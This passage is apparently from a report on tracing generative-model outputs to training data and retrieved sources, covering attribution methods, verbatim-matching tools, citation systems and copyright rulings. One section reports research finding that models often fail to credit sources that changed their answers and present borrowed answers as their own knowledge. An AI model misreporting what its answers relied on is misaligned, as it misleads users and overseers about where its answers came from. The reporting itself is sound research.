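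Forgetting a group shouldn't just damage the model, because a model trained without horses would still try to clean up a noisy picture of one. So GUDA trains the copy to turn such a picture into whichever remaining images could most plausibly lie behind the noise. For generators that work from text, it trains the copy to respond to a prompt in the unwanted style as the original model would respond to the same prompt in another style.

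Murata and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, such as horses and ships. They trained one model on all ten classes and ten more that each left out one class. They then checked which class mattered most to each of 2,048 generated pictures. GUDA picked the same class as retraining for 72.7 per cent of the pictures, and resemblance alone did so for 66.2 per cent. A method can therefore do much of this task just by recognising the subject.

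The GUDA paper argues that adding up the scores of individual images scores a group poorly, because the images' effects interact. But summed scores from DAS, a gradient-based method, agreed with retraining on 71.6 per cent of images, only about 23 images fewer than GUDA. GUDA had a clearer advantage in speed, taking two hours compared with 35 for DAS and 208 for retraining.

GUDA's rankings matched retraining much less closely below first place. Its full ranking of the ten classes scored 0.27 on a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation. GUDA can often identify the most important group, but its scores are an unreliable basis for dividing credit among all ten.

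Art styles were harder to attribute. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, further on pictures in 60 styles and tested 16 of them. GUDA agreed with retraining on the most important style for 45.6 per cent of pictures, against 33.8 per cent for resemblance and 4.7 per cent for AbU, which is no better than chance. The retrained models also started from Stable Diffusion, and each left out a style only from the further training. They therefore kept whatever Stable Diffusion had already learned about that style, so the result covers only the pictures added later.

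GUDA also needs a list of groups in advance, with every training item in exactly one of them, so a painting can't count towards both its artist and a movement. Each group needs its own copy of the model, and making a copy took about 27 minutes per style. At that rate, making copies for the 2,108 artists in Dai and Gifford's larger art collection would take about 40 days, although developers would have to do this only once for each model.

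### Attribution in milliseconds

AbU takes more than two hours to score 100,000 training images for one generated picture, while generating the picture takes 21.5 seconds. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reduces the scoring time to 19 milliseconds by *distillation*, which means training a fast model (the student) to imitate a slow method (the teacher). The teacher, an improved version of AbU, ranked 10,000 training images for each of 5,000 generated pictures. The student learned to turn each image and its caption into a short list of numbers, so that a generated picture and the training images that influenced it get similar lists. Attribution is then a quick search for the most similar lists.

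For each of 110 generated pictures, Wang and colleagues removed the 500 images that each method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the picture then rose by the following amounts.

| How the 500 images were chosen | Rise in loss (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.51 |
| Resemblance, before distillation | 4.88 |
| Distilled student | 5.28 |
| Teacher (improved AbU) | 5.83 |

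The student keeps about three quarters of the teacher's advantage over random removal, compared with 59 per cent for resemblance alone. The student's share is only 45 per cent when measured by the mean squared pixel difference between the original picture and the one generated after retraining. The original AbU also clearly beat random removal here, with a rise of 5.57. Its near-random result in Serrà and colleagues' test may therefore be due to that test's joint removals or different models, rather than a complete failure of the method.

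Distillation also loses information, because the student learns only the order of the images, not how strongly each one influenced the picture. Some image always ranks first, even if none of them made any real difference. A system that uses the student's ranking therefore can't distinguish a picture that depends on one photograph from one that depends on no photograph in particular, and the ranking provides no natural cutoff for the credit set.

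The student also learns its teacher's mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained another student for Stable Diffusion and its training set of 400 million images, but retraining that model was impractical, so they could show only that the student reproduces the teacher's rankings. Those rankings covered just the 100,000 training images most similar to each generated picture, so an influential image that looked quite different could not appear in them.

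Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, use a different teacher. It estimates how much the model's noise removal around the generated picture would change without a training image, rather than the change in loss. Their student takes the generator's internal signals as input and also works in milliseconds. They used the same retraining test as Serrà and colleagues, but compared each method with removing the same number of images at random.

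| Image collection | Teacher | Student | MUCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| ArtBench-10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| MS-COCO | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The student is somewhat less accurate than its teacher on two collections and slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10, where the difference is within the margin of error. It does about as well as MUCS, which takes between 20 minutes and an hour per picture. However, the student works only for the model and dataset it was trained on. The teacher's score is a squared difference, which is never negative, so neither the teacher's score nor the student's shows whether a training image made the picture more or less likely.

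### What retraining can confirm about one output

Agreement with retraining is much better evidence of influence than resemblance is. It shows that the items at the top of a list, taken together, usually matter more than the same number of random items, but not that each item mattered. The top 2 per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, and even the top-ranked image may have had no effect by itself.

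The results are also averages over many pictures. A score of 0.84 means that in about 16 of 100 comparisons, random removal changed a picture more than removing the supposedly influential images did. An artist or a court interested in one picture can't tell from the score whether that picture is among the failures. When researchers remove the images listed as influential for 20 pictures at once, they remove up to 40 per cent of the training data, so a picture can also change because of images on another picture's list.

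Checking the scores for one output requires retraining the model without the items on that output's list, ideally several times, and comparing the results with retraining without the same number of randomly chosen items. Confirming the influence of one particular item requires removing that item alone. In both tests, the evidence comes from the retraining, and the scores only suggest what to remove. Retraining is usually too expensive for a generator trained on hundreds of millions of images, so relying on its scores means assuming that methods that work with 100,000 images also work at that scale.

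## Working systems that match outputs to sources or record inputs

A developer can show sources for an output without estimating how much each one influenced it. Some tools search the training data for text or music that matches the output. Other systems log the documents or recordings that the model received while generating it. Both approaches are fast enough for everyday use because they involve no retraining. Neither a match nor a log entry proves that an item changed the output, but some developers have begun to test whether it did.

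### Finding a response's words in the training data

OLMoTrace is a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo language models. When a user asks an OLMo model a question, the tool highlights phrases in the answer that occur word for word in that data and lists documents that contain them. The paper *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, within a few seconds.

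The tool first finds every phrase in the answer that appears verbatim in the training data. A phrase can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word. The tool also ignores any match inside a longer one. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". If the whole clause occurs in the training data, the tool does not list "built for the 1962" separately.

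Comparing every phrase with every document would take far too long, so the researchers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists the trillions of positions in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that starts at each one. For each token in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that token onwards would fall in this order. The entry that matches this text for longest must come immediately before or after that place, so a single lookup of about 40 steps finds the longest match from that token. The program runs the lookups for all the tokens in parallel.

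Most answers contain many matches, most of them trivial, so the tool keeps only the rarest phrases, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. It measures rarity by multiplying the frequencies of a phrase's tokens in the training data. Four tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the data give 0.01⁴, or one in 100 million. Two tokens that each make up one millionth of the data give one in a trillion, so the tool ranks the shorter phrase as rarer. The researchers previously kept the longest phrases, but these led to less relevant documents.

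For each remaining phrase, the tool retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, picking ten at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping phrases and combines excerpts from the same document. It ranks the documents with BM25, a word-matching search formula, using the user's question and the model's answer together as the query.

Liu and colleagues timed the search and retrieval on 98 conversations from the institute's own use of the models. The answers averaged 458 tokens, and the process took 4.46 seconds on average. It ran on a server without graphics processors but with 40 terabytes of fast disk space. A language model rated 63 per cent of the top-ranked documents, and 55 per cent of the top five, as relevant to the conversation.

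### What a verbatim match is worth

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, so the model could have learned it there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as support for it, since a page might quote a claim only to deny it.

Another of their examples shows why a match is weak evidence that the training text caused the output. OLMo solves a competition math problem by calculating that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, and the line of algebra it writes also appears in its training data. The model may have copied that line, but any correct solution in standard notation could contain it.

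Short matches are also common in text that no model wrote. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, built their own version of the matching procedure and confirmed that it finds the same longest matches as OLMoTrace. While preparing an experiment, they searched the training data of OLMo 3, a newer model, for 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers. They found 826 (41 per cent) in full. Some of these matches may come from copies of the volunteers' collection, but many everyday sentences are ones that several people have written.

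Barmina and colleagues also measured how much training text three open models reproduce. When the prompt was an ordinary sentence, the longest match in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly a dozen words. When the prompt was the opening of a training document, the average was 25 to 32 tokens. At most 3 in 10,000 outputs from ordinary prompts were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document in full. A user can therefore infer very little from a match of a dozen words, but a 50-token match is unusual enough to need an explanation.

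Even a long match may not identify the right document. When the models generated text without a prompt, most of the training text they reproduced was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also found that a model retrained without any exact copy of a passage can often still finish it.

OLMoTrace chooses ten documents at random, which is harmless for exploring the data but would be a poor way to give credit. If a sentence appears on 1,000 pages, the page where it first appeared has a 1 per cent chance of being on the list. The tool also misses any influence that doesn't result in shared wording. Wührl and colleagues point out that string matching may work for some facts but not for style in creative writing.

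### Code with new variable names

A verbatim search can miss copied code if its variables have been renamed. Programmers often rename variables when they copy a function, and a language model can do the same. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether search tools can still find the original. They took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of open-source code and replaced some of the repeated names with random strings. A tool scores 100 if it always ranks the true source first, 50 if always second, and zero if it never finds it.

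| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A seven-token fragment of code seldom contains a renamed variable, which makes it easier for OLMoTrace to match. A 60-token fragment, about the length of a small function, contains about 16 names. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, leaving short pieces that also occur in many other programs.

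HybridSourceTracker, the researchers' own tool, first uses a neural network to turn code into lists of numbers and selects the 100 programs whose lists are closest to the fragment's. It then splits each program into overlapping five-character sequences, keeps a sample of these as fingerprints, and ranks the programs by the share of fingerprints they have in common with the fragment. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints around its name, so most still match.

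The comparison in the table isn't quite even, because HybridSourceTracker's scores seem to come from a test in which only half of the fragments had new names. This probably explains little of the gap, since the tool's average score fell by only four points when the researchers raised the chance of replacing each eligible name from 10 to 60 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that the fragments came from the collection itself, not from a language model. The test therefore shows that the tool can find the source of a known copy, but not that code written by a model has a single source. Gurioli and colleagues excluded more heavily edited code because such a fragment could be a generalisation from many programs.

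Crediting an author requires a record of where the matched file came from. The Stack v2, a collection of code used to train models, keeps each file's repository, its version history and any licence that software could detect, so a match can lead to a name and licence terms. Many training sets lack this information. If a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can't search it.

### Songs that sound alike

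Music tools have to compare sounds rather than words. *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) describes a search of the five million audio clips that trained VampNet, an open music generator. The search uses a neural network to find the training clips most similar to a generated piece. Kim and colleagues report that participants in a listening study largely agreed with the rankings.

Their agreement is good evidence that the clips sound similar, but not that the model used them. Dai and Gifford's experiments with images showed how often similarity and use do not coincide.

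Two songs can also be alike in melody but not in timbre, or the reverse, and networks differ in which similarities they respond to. *ARIA* (2026) divides similarity into three musical aspects for recorded audio and five for written notes, to show which aspect each network responds to most. It also checks whether a method returns nearly the same tracks for every piece, the problem that Han and colleagues studied. For a model that generates written notes, these checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did.

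### Answers with citations

With retrieval-augmented generation, nobody has to guess which documents the model received, because the program that fetched them can keep a list. In Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, an article of July 2026, Jack Hardinges and Irina Bejan describe how such systems turn that list into citations. (Creative Commons is the organisation behind the CC licences.)

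Anthropic's Claude, for example, divides retrieved documents into numbered chunks. It cites the numbers of the chunks that support its statements, and users see these numbers as links. An optional feature copies quotations directly from the chunks, so their wording is exact. Pleias, a company that makes small open models, instead trains its models to write the answer and the supporting quotation together. This method is more flexible because quotations don't have to fit a chunk, but the model can misquote.

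Creative Commons acknowledges that these citations support a statement without showing that the source caused it. They often name a single source when the model drew on several. In research that Creative Commons cites, more than 30 per cent of responses from leading models with web search credited no source. Gurioli and colleagues mention an earlier analysis in which up to 48 per cent of the links that Google's Gemini attached to code led to unrelated material.

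A removal test can check whether a cited document affected the answer. Testing every passage separately can take hundreds of runs for one answer, so researchers look for faster methods. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first and then examines smaller parts of them. ContextCite removes random combinations of passages and uses the results to predict the effect of each passage. If two retrieved articles both contain the answer, removing either one alone may change nothing, as with duplicates in training data.

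This check covers only the answer the user received. Cohen and Zhang's proofs show that it is much harder to provide a guarantee about every answer the system might have given.

### Asking the model what it used

Developers would not need these extra runs if the model could accurately report which sources it relied on. Zhou and colleagues found that most frontier models fail to mention users' suggestions that changed their answers. When they gave a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, science questions along with passages arguing for a wrong answer, it tended to make the opposite mistake, crediting a passage even when it had made no difference. The model scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Three versions trained on the results of removal tests scored between 0.77 and 0.84.

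The researchers had not used these passages in training, so the model had learned something more general than when to credit particular texts. But the improvement varied with the kind of source. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.84 for the output of a tool such as a search engine, and from 0.56 to 0.81 for another AI's answer. It rose only from 0.62 to 0.63 for a note in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, and the training had not included such notes.

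Conflicting sources were harder to handle. When Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B one source supporting the correct answer and another supporting a wrong one, training raised its score only from 0.64 to 0.75. The two trained Qwen models credited another AI's answer in only 8 to 9 per cent of the cases where it had determined their own. This is worrying for search systems, which usually supply several documents that may disagree.

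The model's written reasoning did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning. Its reasoning scored 0.74, but its final answer, which is all the user sees, still scored 0.50.

They also examined 100 mistakes by the version they had trained to give credit in its answers. In 48 of the 50 unnecessary credits, the model would have given the same answer without the credited information. In 32 of the 50 missing credits, the model presented a borrowed answer as its own knowledge. A statement that an answer relied on no source is therefore weak evidence that it relied on none, and the researchers recommend rerunning the model without each source when the stakes are high.

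These questions all had short answers, and the researchers chose sources that pointed to a particular answer. Like the earlier experiments with RAG citations, this work doesn't measure how often the documents cited in everyday search answers shaped those answers.

### Music made from registered recordings

Kim and colleagues designed their music generator, MixAudio, to keep a complete record of its inputs. They build on *attribution by design*, a 2025 proposal by Morreale and colleagues that makes the origin of the supplied music part of the generation process. The user supplies a short recording that sets the timbre of a new part (the *prompt*) and, optionally, a mix that sets its harmony (the *context*), but cannot enter a written description. The model accepts only registered recordings, and the system logs which ones it used for each part, or *stem*, in each section of the track.

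The model processes the recordings as a sequence of tokens, much like the words of a text. The sequence starts with the context, if there is one, followed for each new part by a prompt and the stem that the model generates from it. A label links each prompt to its stem, and shared time positions keep the new stems aligned with the context. The model also receives the section's key and beat positions.

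The log proves which recordings went in. To test whether they had the intended effect, the researchers used 6,810 track sections, with 15,034 stems to generate. The sections came from MixAudio's training data, similar tracks it had not been trained on, and two outside collections.

They first measured how closely each stem resembled its prompt. This measure alone would have been misleading. On one outside collection, stems from the rival generator ACE-Step scored 0.65 for similarity in style to their own prompts, while MixAudio's scored 0.58. But ACE-Step's stems also scored higher against prompts from unrelated tracks, at 0.26 compared with 0.12, because its outputs tend to sound alike. The difference between the two scores better measures how far a stem follows its own prompt, and MixAudio's difference was larger on all four sets of tracks.

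The researchers then replaced one input at a time and generated each stem again. For timbre, unrelated recordings score 0.66 and properly matched ones score 0.92. For harmony, they score 0.02 and 0.20.

| Input replaced | What they compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Timbre with the new prompt | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Prompt | Timbre with the old prompt | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Prompt | Harmony with the context | 0.20 | 0.22 |
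| Context | Harmony with the new context | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Context | Harmony with the old context | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Context | Timbre with the prompt | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The timbre follows the prompt and the harmony follows the context, and replacing either one has little effect on the other property.

When the researchers replaced the context, they also replaced the key and the beat positions, so some of the change in harmony may come from the key label rather than from the recording. They had no key labels for the two outside collections, but the table averages all four sets, so its figures don't separate the two effects.

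These averages also can't settle a dispute about a single stem, which might not follow the general pattern. But anyone with access to the generator can repeat the test on that stem by replacing an input and generating the stem again.

### Copies that the record misses

MixAudio can also reproduce a training recording that nobody supplied as an input. Kim and colleagues looked for such copies among 994 generated stems. They generated half of these from the exact inputs paired with a track during training, because those are the most likely to bring out memorised music. Four search programs compared each stem with the training data and flagged the 171 stems with the closest matches. Three listeners then judged each flagged stem against its match without knowing which program had found it.

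The listeners confirmed 32 reproductions, and in 31 of these the training data contained a second copy of the recording that the prompt came from. The right owner was therefore already in the log, although the listeners couldn't tell whether the music came from the prompt or from the model's memory. Only one stem reproduced a recording whose owner was missing from the log.

One case in 994 is a minimum, because the listeners heard only stems that a program had flagged. Neutune's own program, musicDNA, which compares compositions, flagged 29 of the 32 reproductions, while CLAP, a general-purpose audio network, flagged one. Nearly all of CLAP's other matches had a similar timbre but shared no melody or chords with the generated stem. The researchers did not check bass or drum parts, and MixAudio doesn't generate vocals. The listeners had also co-written the paper, so an independent audit would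 be more convincing.

The one unrecorded copy shows that a removal test can detect that an input was necessary without showing where the copied material came from. The researchers generated that stem eight more times with different random numbers, and the copy appeared every time. It never appeared when they removed the context. A removal test would therefore credit the context recording, but that recording had only triggered the copy. The copied music belonged to someone else, and the model had learned it during training.

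### What the model learned beforehand

Training data also contributes to outputs that copy nothing. In the MixAudio experiments, a prompt lasted one or two seconds, while a section could last up to 40. The model generated the rest of the section using patterns learned from all the recordings in its training data. The log does not list those recordings unless someone also supplied them as inputs. Kim and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the training works and treat compensation for them as a separate matter, which would amount to model-level credit.

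The same gap exists in text. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026) explains that a model can link to a news article it fetches, but whatever it adds to its summary from training has no citation. The link can make this harder to notice, since readers may assume that the whole answer came from the article.

Creative Commons is nevertheless optimistic, and rejects the idea that the technology makes missing credit unavoidable. The article gives four reasons. First, retrieval has made it practical to link answers to documents. Second, researchers are working on ways to find out which sources actually shaped an output. Third, regulators are demanding more disclosure. The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and in June 2026 Britain's competition authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute its search content clearly and accurately.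 Fourth, users now expect to see sources, and buyers in law, medicine and finance increasingly require a record of what an answer was based on.

The case for crediting sources is strong for retrieved documents but much weaker for training data. A retrieval system already has a list of the documents it retrieved, so leaving out citations is mostly a design choice, and removal tests can show whether the citations are accurate. For training data, the required summaries give credit only at the level of the whole model, and Creative Commons itself reports that estimates of influence quickly become unreliable as models grow and that different methods are likely to disagree about the same source.

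Even a correct estimate may trace an output to a text with no recorded author. The article's most practical suggestion for training data is that developers use more carefully selected collections in which every item has a permanent identifier, much as The Stack v2 does for code. They would have to do this before training, because it is very hard to find out afterwards who wrote billions of web pages.

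## What output-level credit can show in copyright and accountability disputes

A copyright dispute over a generative model can raise four separate questions: whether the developer copied the work to train the model, whether the model's parameters contain a copy of it, whether a particular output infringes, and, if the work's licence requires naming the author, whether someone failed to do so. Tracing a single output to its sources is relevant mainly to the last two questions, and it rarely settles either.

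### Copying during training

A developer has to copy works, usually by downloading them, before a model can learn from them. Whether a particular work was copied depends on what is in the dataset, so the best evidence is an inventory, a download log or an admission. Whether the work later affected any output makes no difference to whether it was copied.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, note that developers sued in the United States often concede the copying and argue that it was fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. (Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, has represented defendants in several of these cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.) Federal judges in California accepted the argument for Anthropic and Meta in 2025. A judge in Delaware rejected it for Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool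 on a competitor's material. An appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). None of these cases required anyone to trace an output to its sources.

Evidence about a model's outputs can still bear on whether the copying done to train it was lawful. GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, sued Suno, an American company with a music generator. CMS's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) lists as undisputed that Suno trained its model on six well-known songs. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* (2026), a regional court in Munich, the Landgericht (LG) München I, held on 31 July 2026 that unlicensed training infringes copyright if the model reproduces the works in response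 to relatively simple prompts.

PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* (2026) reports that the court applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and rejected fair use. The order, LG München I (2026), sets a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls the decision the first European ruling that training done entirely outside the EU can lead to liability under German copyright law.

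### Copies inside the model

A trained model is a file that people can copy and distribute. If it contains a copy of a novel, every download of the model also copies the novel, even if nobody ever uses the model to generate it. US courts have not yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work. Lemley and Cooper expect them to find that it does only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort.

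Lemley and Cooper compare Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with a word processor. Microsoft Word can produce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* only if the user types in the whole book. Llama needed only a short passage from the opening to generate a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a 99.2 per cent match. The researchers tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Meta's training data. The model wrote a different story, although it used the name of Kadrey's hero, which the prompt did not contain. The novel had very probably influenced that text, yet Lemley and Cooper see no sign that the model contains a copy of the novel in any meaningful legal sense.

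Some works fall between these extremes and appear in perhaps one of every 1,000 attempts. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, point out that a model can give any text some probability, so showing that an output is possible proves nothing. Its probability has to be high enough to rule out coincidence.

A probability of one in 1,000 is easily high enough to suggest that a model was trained on a passage. Cooper, Lemley and other researchers measured how likely models were to produce passages from books they could not have been trained on, such as sequels published later. Those probabilities ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶, so one in 1,000 is at least ten trillion times higher. This comparison provides much of the evidence that a removal test would, without any retraining, because the later books show how likely a model is to produce text it was not trained on.

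Lemley and Cooper nevertheless doubt that a model legally contains a copy of a work that takes 1,000 attempts to extract. If the model stored that text, they argue, it would also have to store the 999 others it produced along the way. On this view, proving that a model memorised a work does not prove that it contains a copy. They call the conclusion tentative and acknowledge the counterargument that the memorised text may be far more probable than any one of the others.

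The Munich court had already considered the question in November 2025, when it ruled on GEMA's claim against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish that a model memorised a work by comparing the original with the model's output from a simple prompt. Memorisation counts as reproduction because the model holds the work in a fixed physical form from which people can perceive it indirectly. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were long and complex. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that in the Suno case the court compared models to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some detail.

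German copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. In a lecture on the OpenAI case, Förster (2026) explains that the court considered the exception to cover copying works to build a dataset, although GEMA had not sued over that step. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court did not extend the exception to the memorised lyrics because keeping them in the model served no further analysis.

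England's High Court reached the opposite result in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, also in 2025, holding that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. The court noted that the model's parameters do not directly store the pixels of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the parameters. Lemley and Cooper point out that this court considered a different kind of model and different evidence. The model could also have memorised a few images even if most had little effect on it.

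Neither German ruling is settled. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) lists the OpenAI case as pending before Munich's court of appeals, and in October 2026 Kim and colleagues still described the Suno judgment as not final.

A removal test can give the wrong answer about whether a model contains a copy of a work. Copyright protects the work whichever file the model learned it from, but the test usually deletes only one file. The model may still be able to reproduce the work from other copies or near-copies in the training data.

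Extraction is more direct evidence, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model hasn't memorised the work, because newer methods keep finding text that older ones missed. An author can have one book tested, but testing takes too much computation for any developer to list every work that its model contains yet. In earlier work, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used more than a year of graphics-processor time to test about 0.1 per cent of Books3, a collection of roughly 200,000 pirated books. At that rate, testing the whole collection would take one processor more than 1,000 years.

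### Infringing outputs

In the United States, the owner of a work has to prove that the defendant copied it and that the result is substantially similar to the parts that copyright protects. *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service*, a 1991 Supreme Court case about a telephone directory, shows why similarity alone is not enough. In an example that Livni and colleagues quote, the Court imagined two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other. "Neither work is novel, yet both are original", the Court wrote, so each poet can hold a copyright. Independent creation therefore rules out infringement even when two works are identical, whereas someone who copied can infringe with a much less similar work.

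Copyright owners seldom have direct proof of copying, so courts let them prove it indirectly. An owner can show that the defendant had *access*, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work, and that the two works have similarities that copying would explain.

Whether the similarity is substantial is a separate question, and Lemley and Cooper note that the test varies between US courts. Federal courts in California compare the works objectively and then ask how an ordinary audience would respond. Those in New York ask whether the defendant took what lay listeners find pleasing in the original. PPC Land reports that the Munich judges in the Suno case did their own musicological analysis. These methods all compare the output with the work, and none requires an influence score.

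A high score doesn't prove infringement. Suppose work A in the three-work example is a history book, and output 1 states a date that the model could have learned only from A. A has a high score for output 1, but copyright doesn't protect facts, so the output doesn't infringe. Courts have also rejected the idea that training alone makes every output an infringing adaptation. A California judge dismissed such a claim against OpenAI in 2024, and a New York judge dismissed a similar one against Uncharted Labs, a music company, in May 2026.

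An output can also infringe copyright when no training item receives credit for it. If the training data contains two copies of A and either is enough for the model to produce output 1, removing just one copy doesn't change the output. Each copy therefore scores zero in a removal test, even if output 1 repeats A word for word.

A removal test is most useful when coincidence could plausibly explain the similarity between two works, as with a short melody or a stock phrase. Suppose a developer deletes every version of a song from the training data and retrains the model. If the melody no longer appears in the outputs, that is strong evidence that the original model had copied it from the song. If the melody appears as often as before, the model could have learned it from other music. The test would add little for a song's complete lyrics, because coincidence is not a serious possibility.

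Removal tests can also help when the parties disagree about who caused the copying. CMS reports that Suno argued its outputs mainly resulted from GEMA's prompts, but the court held Suno liable. Thyagarajan explains in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that the court in the OpenAI case also held that simple prompts do not shift liability to the user. If a user pastes a song's lyrics into the prompt and the model repeats them, deleting them from the prompt should make them disappear from the output. If the user gave only the title, the lyrics must have come from somewhere else. This test takes seconds and needs no training data.

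### Does a missing influence refute access?

Dai and Gifford suggest that attribution decay could undermine copyright. They consider a company that trains a model on copyrighted works and sells pictures that compete with those works. If the company uses enough data, they write, unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access".

In support, they cite a 1990 guide to the evidence in *NEC v. Intel*. Intel had accused NEC of copying the code inside its processors. NEC hired a programmer who had never seen that code to write a version from scratch, in a "clean room". The new version resembled Intel's too, which suggested that the similarities came from the task itself. A model retrained without a painting is a little like that programmer. NEC used the clean room to show that the similarities had another explanation. It could not use it to deny access to Intel's code, because its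 own engineer had studied that code.

Dai and Gifford's experiments fit that use much better than they fit a denial of access. Access is about whether a work was available, and a work in the training data was available to the model. The experiments depend on this, since they remove paintings from the training data. The developer also copied the work when assembling the dataset, and needs a licence or a defence for that separate act even if the work had little effect on the output.

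The argument would also defeat too many claims at once. If a different artist had painted each of the 30 seascapes in the earlier example, the developer could truthfully tell each artist that the generated picture doesn't depend on their work, even though the model learned the picture from all 30 works together.

A retrained model is proper clean-room evidence only if the developer has removed every version of the disputed painting from the training data, including reproductions and close imitations. Removing one file or one artist's own files is not enough, because other versions may remain. If the model still produced a similar picture after the full removal, the developer would have a good case that the likeness did not come from copying.

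Dai said in Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) that "we might have to rethink what intellectual property means." Grimmelmann, the law professor who commented on the study for MIT, made the narrower point that attribution could have helped distinguish copying from coincidence. If attribution fails, courts can still infer copying the traditional way, from access and similarity. A record of the training data then matters more, because it can prove access directly.

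### Licences that require a name

The CC BY 4.0 licence requires anyone who shares the licensed work, or an adaptation of it, to name the creator, link to the licence and say whether they changed anything. It doesn't restrict uses that the law allows without permission. So when a model's output omits an author's name, the first question is whether the output contains any of the author's protected expression. If the output reproduces most of a CC BY photograph, whoever publishes it probably has to credit the photographer. If the model only learned from the photograph how shadows fall on snow, the licence probably requires nothing for that output, although the copy made for training is a separate legal question.

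This is narrower than the principle behind counterfactual credit attribution (CCA). Livni and colleagues start from the idea that creators should credit any earlier work that influenced the result, which is closer to scholarly practice than to licence terms. A system that satisfies CCA could therefore name many authors whom the licence doesn't require it to name.

Output-level credit still helps in practice here because it shows users whom to name. CC BY allows any reasonable form of credit, including a link to a page with the details, so a developer might argue that a link to a list of all its training works is enough. Such a list would include the photographer, but a reader couldn't use it to find out who took the picture.

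Naming the wrong person can also cause harm. In the OpenAI case, GEMA also complained that the chatbot had violated the original authors' general personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed that part of the claim. Still, songwriters would understandably object to having their names on garbled verses. CCA does not protect against this because it tests only for missing credit.

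### The EU's training summaries

Outsiders often don't know what a training set contains. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's 2025 template for this summary, providers name the main public datasets and, for material they collected from the web, the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

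The summary doesn't have to name individual works, so it is less specific than even a credit set for the whole model. A newspaper that finds its website on the list has good reason to ask whether the developer copied its articles, but it can't tell which articles remained after the developer filtered the data, or which of the model's answers depend on them. A photographer whose small website is missing from the list learns even less, because the site might have fallen outside the top 10 per cent.

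Publishing a summary doesn't make the training lawful, either. Reed Smith reports that, under the Suno ruling, complying with the AI Act is no defence to a copyright claim.

### Who could act on a credit list

People may also want to trace a false or harmful output to find out who is responsible and how to stop it happening again. Their access to the system determines what they can do with a credit list.

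Someone about to publish a generated article can open the credited documents, check the claims against them and read the licences without access to the model. But a user sees only the sources that the developer's system lists, and cannot find out whether it left something out of the training credits.

If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and the log shows that it retrieved a certain leaflet, the developer can delete the leaflet, ask the question again and see whether the mistake disappears. Even if it does, the leaflet's author may not be to blame, because the model could have misread a correct leaflet.

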